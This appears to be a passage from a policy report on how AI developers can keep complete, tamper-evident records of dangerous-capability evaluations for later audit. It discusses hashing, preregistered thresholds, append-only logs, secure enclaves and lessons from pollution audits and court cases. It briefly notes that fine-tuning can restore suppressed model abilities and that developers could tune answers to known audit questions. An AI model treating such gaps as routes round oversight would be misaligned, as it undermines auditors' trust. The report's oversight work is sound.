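The STREAM standard is the closest thing to an agreed list for chemical and biological tests. McCaslin and colleagues developed its 28 criteria with 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a template for any kind of AI evaluation. It covers who the evaluators were, what they evaluated and how, what access and resources they had, who chose and paid them, and who reviewed their work.

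The table sets both against the records in this section.

| Record | STREAM | Audit cards |
|---|---|---|
| Scope and threat scenarios | Attacker, type of misuse and ability of concern | Scope and goal of the evaluation |
| Thresholds and when they were set | Score ranges, and whether the developer set them before testing | How to interpret scores |
| Model version and safeguards | Both, for each test | Whether evaluators had access without safeguards |
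| Questions, prompts, tools and effort | One sample question; methods and limits | Set-up, time, computing power and funding |
| Transcripts and scoring code | One sample answer; description of the grading | Left to standards for each type of test |
| Failed and discarded runs | Number of runs behind the reported score; results under other major conditions | General limitations |
| Expert judgement and dissent | Agreement between graders; notable disagreements | Independent review |
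| The decision | Effect of the results, time to consider them, and what would overturn the conclusion | Not covered |
| Later monitoring | Forecast of near-term performance | When the findings expire, and whether anyone will repeat the test |

STREAM matches the early part of the list well. It also covers the problem in the 46% example, because under its criteria developers should disclose how far refusals affected a test, for instance by giving the number of questions refused. It is weakest on the raw evidence an auditor needs, since a company could meet every criterion and then delete all its transcripts. McCaslin and colleagues designed it for the readers of a published report, who need a good description of the test.

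McCaslin and colleagues warn that a report can satisfy STREAM even if the evaluations in it are "highly flawed", as long as it gives outsiders the information they need to notice the flaws. They also let a developer leave dangerous details out of the public version if an independent party, such as a government AI safety institute, has seen those details and vouches for them.

Audit cards include information about the evaluators themselves, which STREAM mostly lacks. Bommasani and colleagues propose similar disclosures. If an outside firm confirmed the 46%, a reader could see from the card whether the firm had read the transcripts or only the summary table. Staufer and colleagues admit that such disclosures are hard to verify and see the cards as a first step.

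Companies still fall well short of both standards. Of the 23 criteria that Reed and colleagues scored, one or more of the three reports at least partly met 16, and none met the other seven. Scores for individual tests were lower. OpenAI's report on o3 at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test and eight of 22 for another, and Google DeepMind's met at most five of 19 for any test. All three reports came out before STREAM, so the companies didn't have that standard to follow. But a company could improve a good deal by copying what its competitors already report.

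Staufer and colleagues found a similar pattern in 20 evaluation reports written by developers and outside evaluators from 2023 to 2025. They scored each item from zero (absent) to two (comprehensive). The reports averaged 1.25 for what the evaluators tested and 1.15 for how they did it, but only 0.35 for access and resources, and 0.15 for how the evaluators were selected and paid. None stated what would make its findings out of date. A low score means that information was missing from the report. That information may well be on file elsewhere, and its absence from the report doesn't mean the evaluators did anything wrong.

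A company that keeps the full list could use a STREAM report as an index to its archive. McCaslin and colleagues found that many of the criteria need only a few sentences, so the report would take little extra work, though the archive would take more.

### New tests and interviews

In the 46% example, the transcripts show that the model refused 20 questions, but not what it would have answered. To find out, the auditor has to put those 20 questions to a version of the model without safeguards. If it gets eight or more right, the total reaches at least 100 out of 200, which meets the threshold. If it gets seven or fewer right, the company's conclusion stands, though still with a wide margin of error. The new test might take an afternoon and would settle the argument over the refusals better than rereading the transcripts.

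*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) distinguishes several kinds of access. Black-box access lets an auditor only send the model inputs and read its outputs. White-box access also lets the auditor study the model's internal workings and train it further. The records in this section fall mostly under what the paper calls outside-the-box access: documentation, code, data and internal test findings.

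An auditor needs access to the model to try a new attack, and to the documents to find out when the company set its threshold. Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*, similarly distinguish controls, such as documentation and oversight, from testing. They treat the two as complementary and rank neither above the other.

A file also covers only the tests that somebody thought to run. Casper and colleagues point out that further training on a small number of examples can bring back abilities that a developer has trained a model to suppress. If the developer never tried this, its archive could contain thousands of accurately recorded refusals and still give a misleading impression of what the model could do for someone who wanted to misuse it. This matters most for models that anyone can download and retrain.

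*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors need at least black-box access, because it gives them concrete evidence about the system they are auditing. Casper and colleagues think auditors need more than that, partly because a developer that knows their questions can adjust the model's answers without fixing the underlying fault. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors run their tests in secure environments where the company can't watch. They would also have auditors check that the model under test is the one the company has released, which requires a record of the exact version.

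A company that wants others to be able to check its decision later should keep a working copy of the model, which may no longer be on sale when someone questions the assessment. If the company tested a version without safeguards, it should keep a copy of that too. That version is dangerous to store, perhaps more so than the transcripts, so a company might reasonably prefer to have an outsider run the extra tests soon after release and keep those results instead.

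Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance that an audit could provide, and the difference between the lower two depends largely on this kind of evidence. At the lowest level, auditors spend a few weeks on one system and rely heavily on what the company tells them. They can find dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, but not gaps between the company's documents and its practice. At the next level, they spend months and base their conclusions mainly on direct evidence, for instance by reproducing the company's own tests, and they should be able to detect cherry-picked results. Very roughly, an audit might cost $300,000 to $600,000 at the lowest level and $1 million or more at the next. Auditors need the original prompts, tools and scoring code as well as the model to reproduce a test, so better records might lower the cost of the more expensive audit.

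Auditors also need to talk to staff. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have access to decision logs, meeting notes and internal risk assessments, but add that they may have to interview people to verify this material and to explore anything the company documented poorly. METR's correspondence with Anthropic, which exposed the error about the staff survey, served much the same purpose.

The PCAOB's rule on oral explanations seems about right for AI as well, because memory is so unreliable after two years. An interview may be most useful for finding records that the auditor didn't know to ask for. A tester who remembers a third run can tell the auditor which folder its log is in, and the log will be better evidence than the tester's memory.

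## How to keep the records complete, unaltered and secure

A test log is better evidence than a tester's memory only if nobody has edited the log. Developers can show an auditor that a record is the original in several ways, and the stronger ones involve someone outside the company.

### Version history and hashes

Most software teams use a version control program such as Git, which saves every change to a document along with the author's name and the time. An auditor can use this history to see how an honest company's records changed, for instance that a threshold rose from 60% to 75% in May. But the history is weak evidence if the company is dishonest, because the time comes from the author's own computer and an administrator can replace the whole history with an altered one.

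A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint that a program calculates from a file. With SHA-256, a common method, the hash is 64 characters long whether the file is a one-line memo or a terabyte of model weights. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing "60%" to "75%" in a long memo gives a completely different one. No one has publicly shown a practical way to make a second file with the same SHA-256 hash.

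*Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) describes a project that built hashes into its everyday work. Before generating any data, the researchers put their predictions, pass criteria, exact prompts and judging scripts in one file and wrote its hash in the header. Every time someone changed the project, a program recalculated the hash and blocked the change if it no longer matched the one in the header. To fix a flawed criterion, the researchers had to create a new version and flag the deviation in their results. This prevents a colleague from quietly editing the file, but whoever controls the project could still switch off the check.

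### Lodging a test plan before the test

The developer that raised its threshold from 60% to 75% after seeing a score of 63% could take the following steps to let outsiders check this later.

1. In March the developer puts the threshold, the scoring rules, the prompts and the list of planned tests in a single file, and adds a long random string.
2. It calculates the file's hash and sends only the hash to an outsider, such as a government institute or an audit firm.
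3. The outsider notes the date and the developer's name, signs a receipt and keeps a copy of the hash.
4. The developer runs the tests in May. When it changes the threshold, it writes a new version of the file, lodges a new hash and keeps the old file.
5. Two years later, an auditor asks the developer for the files and the outsider for the hashes.
6. She calculates each file's hash herself and compares it with the outsider's copy.

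If the hashes match, she is reading exactly what the developer had in March. She can see that the 75% version came after the score and ask why. If the developer produces only the 75% version and claims it dates from March, the hashes won't match. A mismatch doesn't prove dishonesty, because re-saving a document with different formatting also changes the hash. The developer therefore has to store the lodged file untouched.

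The random string stops the outsider from guessing the contents. Without it, someone who knew everything in the file except the threshold could calculate the file's hash with each whole number from 0 to 100 as the threshold and see which one matched.

An automatic timestamping service is cheaper than an institute or an audit firm, but weaker for this purpose. *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)* (Adams, Cain and colleagues, 2001) requires the service to sign a token that ties the hash to a time, and forbids it to identify the requester in the token. A developer could therefore timestamp six plans in March, with thresholds from 50% to 75%, and show the auditor only the 65% plan after the model scored 63%. An institute or firm that files every hash under the developer's name can tell the auditor that there were six.

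Hash methods can also become less secure over time. The 2001 standard used SHA-1 as an example, and in 2017 researchers made two different files with the same SHA-1 hash. A company that keeps a record for ten years may need to lodge a new hash, made with a newer method, before the old method fails.

The lodged hash shows that the plan existed by March, but not that testing hadn't already begun. The developer could have tested the model privately in February and picked a threshold to suit the results. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) avoided this problem by using models that didn't exist yet. The researchers lodged their plan with an outside registry on 25 March 2026 and tested six models that companies released after that date. A developer could similarly lodge its threshold before it finished training the model.

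Test logs offer some further evidence of the order of events. In *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* (2026), each log includes the version of the test code that produced it, and the researchers published hashes of the logs. Faking the order would require fabricating hours of test output containing millions of tokens (words or parts of words). This would be very hard for a small research team, but probably not for a frontier developer.

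Anthropic has used hashes to commit itself to findings that it couldn't yet publish. More than 99% of the software vulnerabilities its model Claude Mythos Preview had found were still unpatched in April 2026. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) therefore published hashes of some of the findings and promised to replace each hash with a link to the hashed document within 135 days of reporting the vulnerability to the affected party. A developer could also publish hashes of dangerous biological results, but some of those documents may never be safe to release, in which case only an auditor could check them against their hashes.

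### False records and missing ones

Hashing a record doesn't show that it was true when the developer wrote it. If a file written in March describes three-hour sessions with virologists that never took place, its hash will still match two years later.

A matching hash also doesn't show that the file is complete. For that, a developer can keep an append-only log, where people can add entries but can't remove any without leaving a trace. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (2026) describes a simple version in which each entry includes the hash of the one before. If someone alters entry 40, its hash no longer matches the copy in entry 41. To hide the change, they would have to recalculate the hash in every later entry.

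A developer that runs its own log could rewrite past entries and recompute their hashes in seconds. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) notes that the integrity checks on Amazon's cloud logs similarly rely on trusting Amazon, so they fail if Amazon is a party to the dispute. The remedy is to send the log's latest hash to an outsider at regular intervals. If the developer does this every evening, it can rewrite only the current day's entries without detection.

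An outsider can check the log without a full copy if its hashes are arranged in a branching structure called a Merkle tree. Public logs of the certificates that browsers use to recognise genuine websites work this way. Anyone can check a small number of hashes to confirm that an entry is present and that nobody has rewritten earlier entries. According to *Right to History* (2026), a log of 80 million events needs only about 3 kilobytes of proof.

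A log can't show a test that nobody entered in it, so the testing software should create an entry when a run starts, before anyone knows the score. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026), which proposes a way to certify discoveries by AI research agents, goes further by penalizing abandoned tests. Each audit that researchers start uses up part of a fixed allowance for error, even if they never finish it. If a developer allowed itself a 5% chance of wrongly finding a model to be below the threshold, and split this evenly over five attempts, each attempt could have at most a 1% chance of that error. A run that the developer dropped because it was going badly would still count as one of the five.

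A team that wanted to cheat could still run the test on a machine that wasn't connected to the log. An auditor might catch this by comparing the log with records the safety team doesn't control, such as bills for computing time and the biologists' invoices.

### Tests that nobody can run again

A company can keep every document intact and still be unable to repeat a test for an outsider, because the AI model it tested may no longer be available. In *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, Sarkar (2026) tested how consistently eight AI models identified the parts of a prompt. Four of the eight were no longer available ten weeks later. Another model had returned no usable answers, and Sarkar suspected that his own time limit had cut it off. He couldn't check because that model was also unavailable by the time he looked into it.

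Repeating a test doesn't reproduce its transcripts, even when the model is still available. Sarkar sent models the same request several times, and for 72% of model and prompt combinations, the answers didn't all identify the same parts. A rerun can show whether a score was roughly right, but only the stored transcript shows what the testers saw. Sarkar recommends keeping the raw output of every run and publishing the measurement date.

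A commercial model may not stay available for two years. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues, 2026) examined 8,931 mentions of models in biomedical papers. In 42% of them, the model had already been retired when the paper came out or was due to be retired within two years. The median time from publication to retirement was 538 days. The biomedical papers used AI for medical research and didn't assess its risks, but anyone retesting a model through the same commercial services would face the same deadlines.

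The deadlines are also getting shorter. *When the Model Retires* (2026) cites trackers that put the typical life of a model at 6 to 12 months, down from 18 to 24. OpenAI plans to shut down o3, the model that SecureBio retested, on 11 December 2026. After that, an outsider who doubts the original virology scores won't be able to repeat SecureBio's check through OpenAI's standard service.

The tools around a model also disappear. OpenAI set 30 November 2026 as the shutdown date for its evaluation dashboard and graders. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists three settings, including the one that controls how random answers are, that no longer work in the October 2026 version of its programming interface. A tester who used those settings can't send the same request through that version.

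The model that graded the answers may also be unavailable by the time of an audit. For their study of vanishing models, Wolfrath and colleagues used a version of GPT-4o to extract model names from papers. OpenAI plans to retire that version on 14 January 2027. Microsoft's cloud, where they accessed it, may keep it longer, but eventually it will be unavailable there too. If a developer used such a model to grade 200 virology answers, an auditor would need the grader's saved output for every answer, because she couldn't generate it again once the model was retired.

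### What developers keep

A developer can stop offering a model to customers but keep its weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model behaves. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promises to preserve the weights of every model it has publicly released, and of models in significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, called this a step beyond anything he had seen at other AI labs.

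The promise ensures that Anthropic could still run an old model for an auditor, but doesn't require it to. The company retired Claude Opus 4 in June 2026 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in November, and it acknowledges that researchers lose access to retired models. It says the cost of keeping models publicly available rises roughly in line with their number, and it hopes to reopen past models at some point. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, that model remains open to paying subscribers, and to programmers on request, after its retirement in January 2026. Anthropic has not promised this for other models.

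OpenAI gives at least six months' notice before retiring a generally available model, compared with Anthropic's 60 days. OpenAI says some developers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity afterwards, but its retirement policy doesn't commit to keeping the weights.

Anthropic's promise may not cover a version without safeguards that the company used only for testing, though an auditor of the biological weapons case would want that version most. A promise that lasts only as long as the company also doesn't help if the company fails, which is when someone else might most need the files.

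Archived weights also need a hash because, as Wolfrath and colleagues point out, providers can update a model without changing its name. If the developer filed a hash of the weights at the time of the test, the auditor can check that the archived model is the one that produced the score.

### Storage is cheaper than reading

Companies sometimes object to keeping transcripts because of the volume. Some simple arithmetic suggests that disk space is the least of their problems.

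| Task | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Storing 1,000 transcripts of 20,000 tokens, at about 4 bytes per token | 1,000 × 20,000 × 4 bytes | 80 megabytes |
| Storing a model with one trillion parameters, at 2 bytes each | 1,000,000,000,000 × 2 bytes | 2 terabytes |
| Reading the 1,000 transcripts, at 10 minutes each | 10,000 minutes | About 167 hours |

The transcripts would fit on a phone, and the model on a portable drive. At 2 cents per gigabyte per month, storing one copy of the model for ten years would cost about $4,800, and storing the transcripts about 20 cents. Paying an expert $150 an hour to read the transcripts once would cost about $25,000.

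Ten minutes per transcript is also optimistic. A 20,000-token transcript is roughly 15,000 words, which takes about an hour to read properly, so reading all of them would take closer to 1,000 hours. Modern tests in which a model works by itself for many hours produce much longer transcripts. If each were 100 times longer, the full set would still take up only 8 gigabytes, but no human could read it in a reasonable time.

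An auditor can save a lot of time by sampling. Skimming 29 random transcripts takes about five hours and will very probably reveal a fault that spoiled one run in ten. She could also have an AI model search the rest for refusals or error messages. Both methods require the developer to keep the whole set, because otherwise the auditor can only check the transcripts that someone at the company chose to keep.

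These figures exclude the cost of security. A disk holding a frontier model or pathogen transcripts needs guards, restricted networks and people to run them, which can easily cost more than the disk.

### Deletion duties and orders to preserve

The duty to delete personal data rarely conflicts with keeping transcripts of a laboratory test in which paid experts ask about viruses. It matters more for evidence from ordinary use, such as the conversations a developer reviews after release to check whether its safeguards work. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the people in those conversations can also ask for their data to be erased.

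The GDPR makes exceptions for data that an organisation has a legal duty to keep or needs for legal claims. A developer with a clear statutory duty to retain transcripts could rely on the first exception, but one that keeps them voluntarily for a possible audit has a weaker case. Vague retention rules can therefore lead a cautious privacy lawyer to advise deleting the transcripts.

A court order can override a company's deletion schedule. In May 2025, a judge in a copyright case brought by The New York Times and others ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, including ones that users had asked it to delete. OpenAI objected that this broke its privacy promises to users. Its duty to preserve new conversations ended that September. While such an order is in force, the company has to suspend routine deletion of everything the order covers, which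 is hard if it doesn't know where its copies are.

A company can delete conversations and still keep an append-only log if it puts only hashes in the log and stores the contents elsewhere. When it deletes a conversation, the hash remains and shows that a record once existed. The company should add a random string to each conversation before hashing it and delete the string along with the conversation. Otherwise, someone could guess a short message and confirm the guess by comparing its hash with the one in the log.

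The company also needs a deletion log. Each entry should give the type of record, the number of items, the date, the rule that required or allowed the deletion, and the person who approved it. Entries should not repeat any personal details. If 600 transcripts are missing, an auditor can then check whether somebody deleted them on schedule under a two-year rule or the day after a complaint. The auditor may still suspect that the company chose a short schedule on purpose.

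### Records that few people should see

The files differ too much in danger to share one archive and one password, so a developer could keep three stores. The largest would hold the plans, minutes, scoring code and harmless transcripts. Another would hold anything with personal data in it and have its own deletion schedule. The smallest would hold hazardous transcripts and models without safeguards, on encrypted machines with no internet connection.

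Each store needs a named custodian and a deputy, preferably from outside the team whose work it documents. For the hazardous store, the company could split the encryption key among three custodians, so that any two can open it. A dishonest employee then can't copy the files alone, and the files stay accessible if one custodian leaves or loses her part of the key. The third part could go to a government institute, which would give an outsider some say over access, but the institute could open the files only with one of the company's custodians.

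An auditor can read hazardous transcripts on the company's premises and take away only a list of their hashes. The list wouldn't help anyone make a weapon, but a later auditor could use it to request the same files and confirm that nobody had changed them. The Illinois rule lets companies restrict copying and note-taking. The list would reduce this problem, since the auditor could at least prove which files she had read.

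Hashes are also useful for redacted documents. Anthropic removed passages from its public risk report on Claude Mythos Preview because they might help someone misuse a model or were commercially sensitive, and gave the full text to an internal team. If a company publishes a hash of the full text alongside the redacted version, a regulator who later gets the full text can check that the company hasn't changed it. Hashing each passage separately would let the company disclose one passage and prove that it is original without revealing the others.

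### Checking a test without seeing its contents

Some evidence is too sensitive for testers and developers to want to share with each other. A tester may fear that a developer will train its next model on the secret test questions, and the developer won't hand over its model's weights. Several groups are trying to let both sides check a test anyway.

The usual method uses a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that encrypts everything in its memory so even the computer's owner can't read it. The chip also signs a hash of the software it is running, a step called attestation. Each side compares this hash with the one it expects before sending data to the enclave.

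*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot in which Google sent the weights of its model Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite into an enclave, and the non-profit AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) sent in secret test prompts on subjects such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. No model had ever processed these prompts. AVERI decrypted and judged the model's outputs itself without ever having the weights, and Google never saw the prompts.

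The guarantee was weaker than this suggests. An enclave protects its users as long as the cloud provider and the chip maker don't collude against them, but here the cloud provider was Google, which also owned the model. Google's services also checked the attestation. Some of the model's code was proprietary, so AVERI had to accept the arrangement without being able to inspect all of the code. Trask and colleagues disclose these last two problems and plan to revisit them. They found that legal agreements and code review now delay such tests more than computing costs do.

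Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a system in which a secure enclave signs a statement linking the hashes of the model, the test code and the questions to the final score, and publishes it in a public log. Anyone can check that a particular model got that score on that test, which rules out mixing up results or quoting a different version's score. Their prototype ran a small, compressed model on ordinary processors and cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $0.12 for the uncompressed model on a graphics chip without an enclave. They expect newer hardware to reduce the overhead to about fivefold.

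Zero-knowledge proofs would remove the need to trust a chip maker. They let a company prove mathematically that it ran a calculation correctly, without revealing the model or the questions. But *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) concludes that they still require far too much computing for models with tens of billions of parameters.

An attested score can also give an auditor too little information. The enclave in Schnabl and colleagues' design releases one overall result and keeps nothing afterwards. If that result were the 46% from the virology example, the auditor could be certain the model got 46%, but she would not learn that it had refused 20 of the questions. To find that out, she would need the enclave to save an encrypted copy of the transcripts before it shuts down, and someone other than the developer to hold the key.

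## Whether records kept for auditors are truthful

A company can hash a false record and store it securely as easily as a true one. Measuring how often staff write down what they know requires comparing their records with what happened. Most attempts to do this have been outside AI, and the best comparison concerns factories in western India.

### A survey of people who keep records

Chappidi and colleagues, who coined the term "accountability capture", also asked 100 people about record-keeping at work. They recruited 400 professionals with software experience through Prolific, an online platform for finding research participants, then invited those who said they had worked with or managed algorithmic systems until 100 had responded in full. The 100 came from 21 countries and industries such as commerce and finance, and most had five years' experience or less.

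| What participants reported | Number out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Record-keeping changed their organisation | 58 (50 said for the better) |
| Employees changed their behaviour after it began | 22 |
| Employees tried to resist or evade it | 23 |
| The organisation had found faults in its records | 16 |
| An outside body had queried or challenged the records | 11 |
| The organisation used records to monitor or improve staff performance | 47 |
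| The organisation kept records to comply with laws and regulations | 31 |

Far more people described an improvement than a deterioration, which gives some support to the case for record-keeping. One said that colleagues "became more serious about the need for documenting what is relevant".

One participant reported seeing people make "mass changes to information so that it fits their KPI requirements" (KPIs are performance targets) and then change it back after the audit. The auditor would have found data that was consistent but false. An append-only log would have recorded both changes.

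That is one anecdote, and not all of the 23 reports of resistance involved lying. Some were about employees who avoided the system because they found the software difficult. But the survey may also have missed some falsification, since participants could report only what they had noticed, and skilful falsification is hard to notice. The answers are all self-reported, and people who sign up for paid research are not a random sample of those who work with algorithms. The survey also wasn't about frontier developers.

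The survey does suggest a motive for altering records that people tend to overlook when they focus on auditors. Those who altered their data wanted to meet their own targets, and more of the organisations surveyed used records to manage staff than to comply with the law. A tester whose manager judges her by the test log has a reason to tidy it even if no outsider ever reads it. Chappidi and colleagues suggest that organisations could restrict the use of records for managing staff, which would take a developer little effort.

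### Pollution readings in Gujarat

A survey can show that people evade record-keeping, but not how many records are false. Researchers in the Indian state of Gujarat could measure the number of false records because they could return to the factories and repeat the readings.

Gujarat's High Court has required heavily polluting factories to submit a yearly audit since 1996. An auditor, chosen and paid by the factory, visits three times a year, measures the pollutants in its waste water and chimney smoke, and reports to the state's pollution regulator. The court's safeguards require audit teams to get a new certificate every two years, bar any firm from auditing a factory for more than three years in a row, and allow a firm to lose its certificate for filing inaccurate reports. Even so, regulators, auditors and factories all agreed that the reports were unreliable. A factory could buy one for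 $200 to $300, less than it cost to take the samples.

In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the regulator to test an alternative. They randomly assigned 233 of 473 factories to a new four-part system for 2009 and 2010, while the other 240 continued to hire their own auditors.

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
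2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900), enough to cover the work. Factories under the old system reported paying about 24,000 on average.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, the fee depended on how well an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

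Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also took repeat readings at some of the factories under the old system, without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported 7% of readings there as over the legal limit for particulates, the fine solid matter in smoke, but the colleges found 59% over it. The auditors' readings also clustered suspiciously just under the limit.

| Measure | Old system | New system |
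|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particulate readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Repeat particulate readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |

The auditors misreported very clean factories as well as dirty ones. Duflo and colleagues suggest that writing down a number just under the pollution limit was cheaper than properly measuring a very low one.

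Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, for different factories. Firms that had filed false reports under the old system were much more accurate under the new one, where the same firm was about 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit. Hiring more honest auditors therefore does not explain the improvement.

Factories in the new system also cut their pollution. About six months after the last audit, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of factories in the old system. The fall was mostly in water pollution and mostly at the dirtiest factories, which faced the harshest penalties. The share of readings within the limit barely changed. Capping the highest 1% of readings shrinks the average fall to 0.11 standard deviations, because its size depends on a few extremely dirty factories in the old system. Duflo and colleagues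 argue against capping these readings, because other samples from the same factories were also far above average.

Truthful reports probably reduced pollution because the regulator was willing to act on them. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the factories. A regulator that never penalised anyone might have received more truthful reports without any fall in pollution.

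The experiment can't show which of the four parts mattered most, since every factory in the new system got all of them. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy began to affect pay, which suggests the bonus helped. But the bonus began for everyone at once, so there was no random comparison. Duflo and colleagues also expect the parts to depend on one another. For example, a factory could still bribe a well-paid auditor if nobody checked the readings. Some false reporting continued even with all four parts, as the 39% in the table shows.

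### When a company chooses and pays its auditor

The Gujarat experiment is only indirect evidence about whether AI developers' staff keep honest records, because the false records in Gujarat were the auditors' own, while in AI risk assessment the staff write most of the records and the auditor reads them. An auditor who hopes to be hired again next year has little reason to ask about a gap in a log, and staff who expect this have less reason to fill the gap.

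The Illinois law addresses part of this by forbidding financial ties between developer and auditor, and payment that depends on the audit's result. But the developer still chooses the auditor and can switch to another the following year. Duflo and colleagues point out that in such a market, an auditor gains from a reputation for leniency because it attracts customers. Banning payment by result doesn't remove that incentive, which may be stronger for frontier AI than for factories, because there are so few large developers that losing one could cost an auditor much of its income.

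There are also reasons to expect AI auditors to be more honest than Gujarat's. Illinois will require developers to publish a redacted copy of each report, and an audit firm would be embarrassed if a client had a serious accident after a clean report. In Gujarat, the regulator thought the reports were useless for enforcement and reviewed them mostly as a formality, so an auditor risked very little by inventing a number.

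However, publicity did not protect credit ratings, which investors study closely. Duflo and colleagues cite research comparing two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies probably had more business at stake. Another study found that one agency's surveillance team judged complex debt products more accurately than the team that dealt with clients, and that the difference between their judgements predicted later downgrades.

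A government could try the Gujarat system on AI by charging developers a fee, assigning auditors from an approved list, and paying a second team to repeat a random fifth of the tests. The repeat tests would be harder to interpret than pollution readings. Competent people using the same instrument on a chimney should get similar numbers, but AI test scores also depend on how well the tester writes prompts, so two competent testers can get quite different scores from the same model. Even if the second team had the original prompts and tools, a modest difference wouldn't prove that anyone had lied.

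Assigning auditors at random might also be awkward if only three or four firms could do the work and some of them advised a competitor of the developer. It would be easier to pay auditors from a central fund, or to have someone other than the developer choose them.

Legislatures have rarely passed reforms of this kind. When Congress overhauled the auditing of American companies in 2002, three former heads of the financial regulator testified that companies should have to change auditors regularly, but Congress did not require it. In 2013, Duflo and colleagues knew of no enacted reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors.

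### Deleted chats and privileged emails at Google

Gujarat's auditors put false numbers into required records. Critics of record-keeping worry more about what people never write down, or write where it won't be preserved. Three American judges examined this problem at Google, in antitrust cases about its app store, search engine and advertising business.

Google's internal chat system deleted one-to-one messages after 24 hours unless an employee changed the setting. In a lawsuit over Google's app store, brought by the maker of the game Fortnite and others, Judge James Donato found that Google had left each employee to decide which chats to keep, despite its duty to preserve evidence. He called this an "intentional failure to preserve relevant evidence" and told the jury it could assume the missing chats would have hurt Google's case.

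The Google critic Ben Edelman, in *Google Discovery Violations in Epic Games v. Google*, quotes the company's defence that it had taken reasonable steps and that the law doesn't demand perfection. The company also said the other side had not explained why chats would contain anything missing from Google's "massive corpus" of emails, contracts and strategy documents. Nobody can test this now, because the chats no longer exist. Judge Donato thought they could have contained relevant evidence.

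Google's staff also marked ordinary emails as legally privileged. According to Edelman's *Google Android Tying Confirmed Unlawful*, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, admitted marking emails as privileged to show they were confidential, not to get legal advice. Donato called the practice a "frankly astonishing abuse" of the privilege. In the search case, Judge Amit Mehta was "taken aback" by how far Google went to avoid leaving written evidence for regulators and opponents in court. In the advertising case, Judge Leonie Brinkema wrote that Google's conduct "may well be sanctionable".

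This is strong evidence for the critics' claim that fear of lawsuits changes what a company keeps. It comes from rulings by courts that heard Google's side, and Google is itself a frontier developer. But the cases concerned competition law, and they don't show that Google's AI safety staff do the same. The cases are also unrepresentative, since judges look closely at a company's deletion habits only when an opponent has complained about them.

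The cases are weaker evidence that people stop being candid. Staff may have written frankly in the chats because they expected the messages to vanish, which meant no outsider could read them later. Similarly, if a developer's biologists discussed a worrying result in disappearing messages and then wrote a bland memo, the people making the decision would know about the worry but the auditor would not.

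Judges Mehta and Brinkema both ruled against Google on the evidence that survived, even though the company had moved conversations to chats that were later deleted. Neither judge penalised it for the deletions. Large organisations apparently find it hard to work without writing important things down, even when their lawyers would prefer that they didn't. But a company that noticed the lack of a penalty might conclude that deletion was worth the risk.

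An obvious precaution for AI risk assessments is to store messages in the testing team's channels automatically, with no setting for staff to change. Some people would then use the phone, but calls are slower and reach fewer people, and a company can't easily run a complicated set of tests by phone alone. An auditor could also check the number of messages. If a team sends 300 a day for a month but 20 a day in the week it gets its worst result, the auditor should ask how else the team was communicating that week.

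An auditor can also check privilege labels without reading the protected material, by asking an independent lawyer to examine a random sample of the documents the developer has withheld. If half of the sample turns out to be ordinary test reports, the auditor should doubt the labels on the rest.

### Protecting companies' own environmental audits

If fear of lawsuits makes records less honest, a law that removes the fear should make them more honest. American states tried such laws in the 1990s. Many companies that audited their own pollution had become alarmed when Colorado took action against the brewer Coors over violations that Coors had found and reported itself. They argued that no company would look hard for problems if the findings could be used to punish it.

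Oregon passed the first law protecting companies' environmental self-audits in 1993. Some states granted a privilege, which keeps the audit out of court, and some granted immunity, which reduces or removes the penalty for violations a company reports. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) reproduces a list from August 2001 in which five states had only a privilege, Rhode Island had only immunity, and others had both. One of the five was Illinois, which will soon require audits of AI developers.

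*State Environmental Audit Privileges* (1997) reports that supporters of laws keeping environmental audits confidential expected them to encourage "searching self-audits" and so improve compliance, while opponents objected to the secrecy. Much of the writing on the subject was abstract, but when the National Conference of State Legislatures, an association of state lawmakers, studied the laws' effects, it found no basis for industry's argument that they led to more or better audits.

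That counts against the claim about candour, but not decisively, because a company might conduct the same number of audits under a privilege and write each one more frankly. To detect this, someone would have to compare the protected audits with the actual state of the factories, as Duflo and colleagues did with audits in Gujarat, and the privilege makes that difficult.

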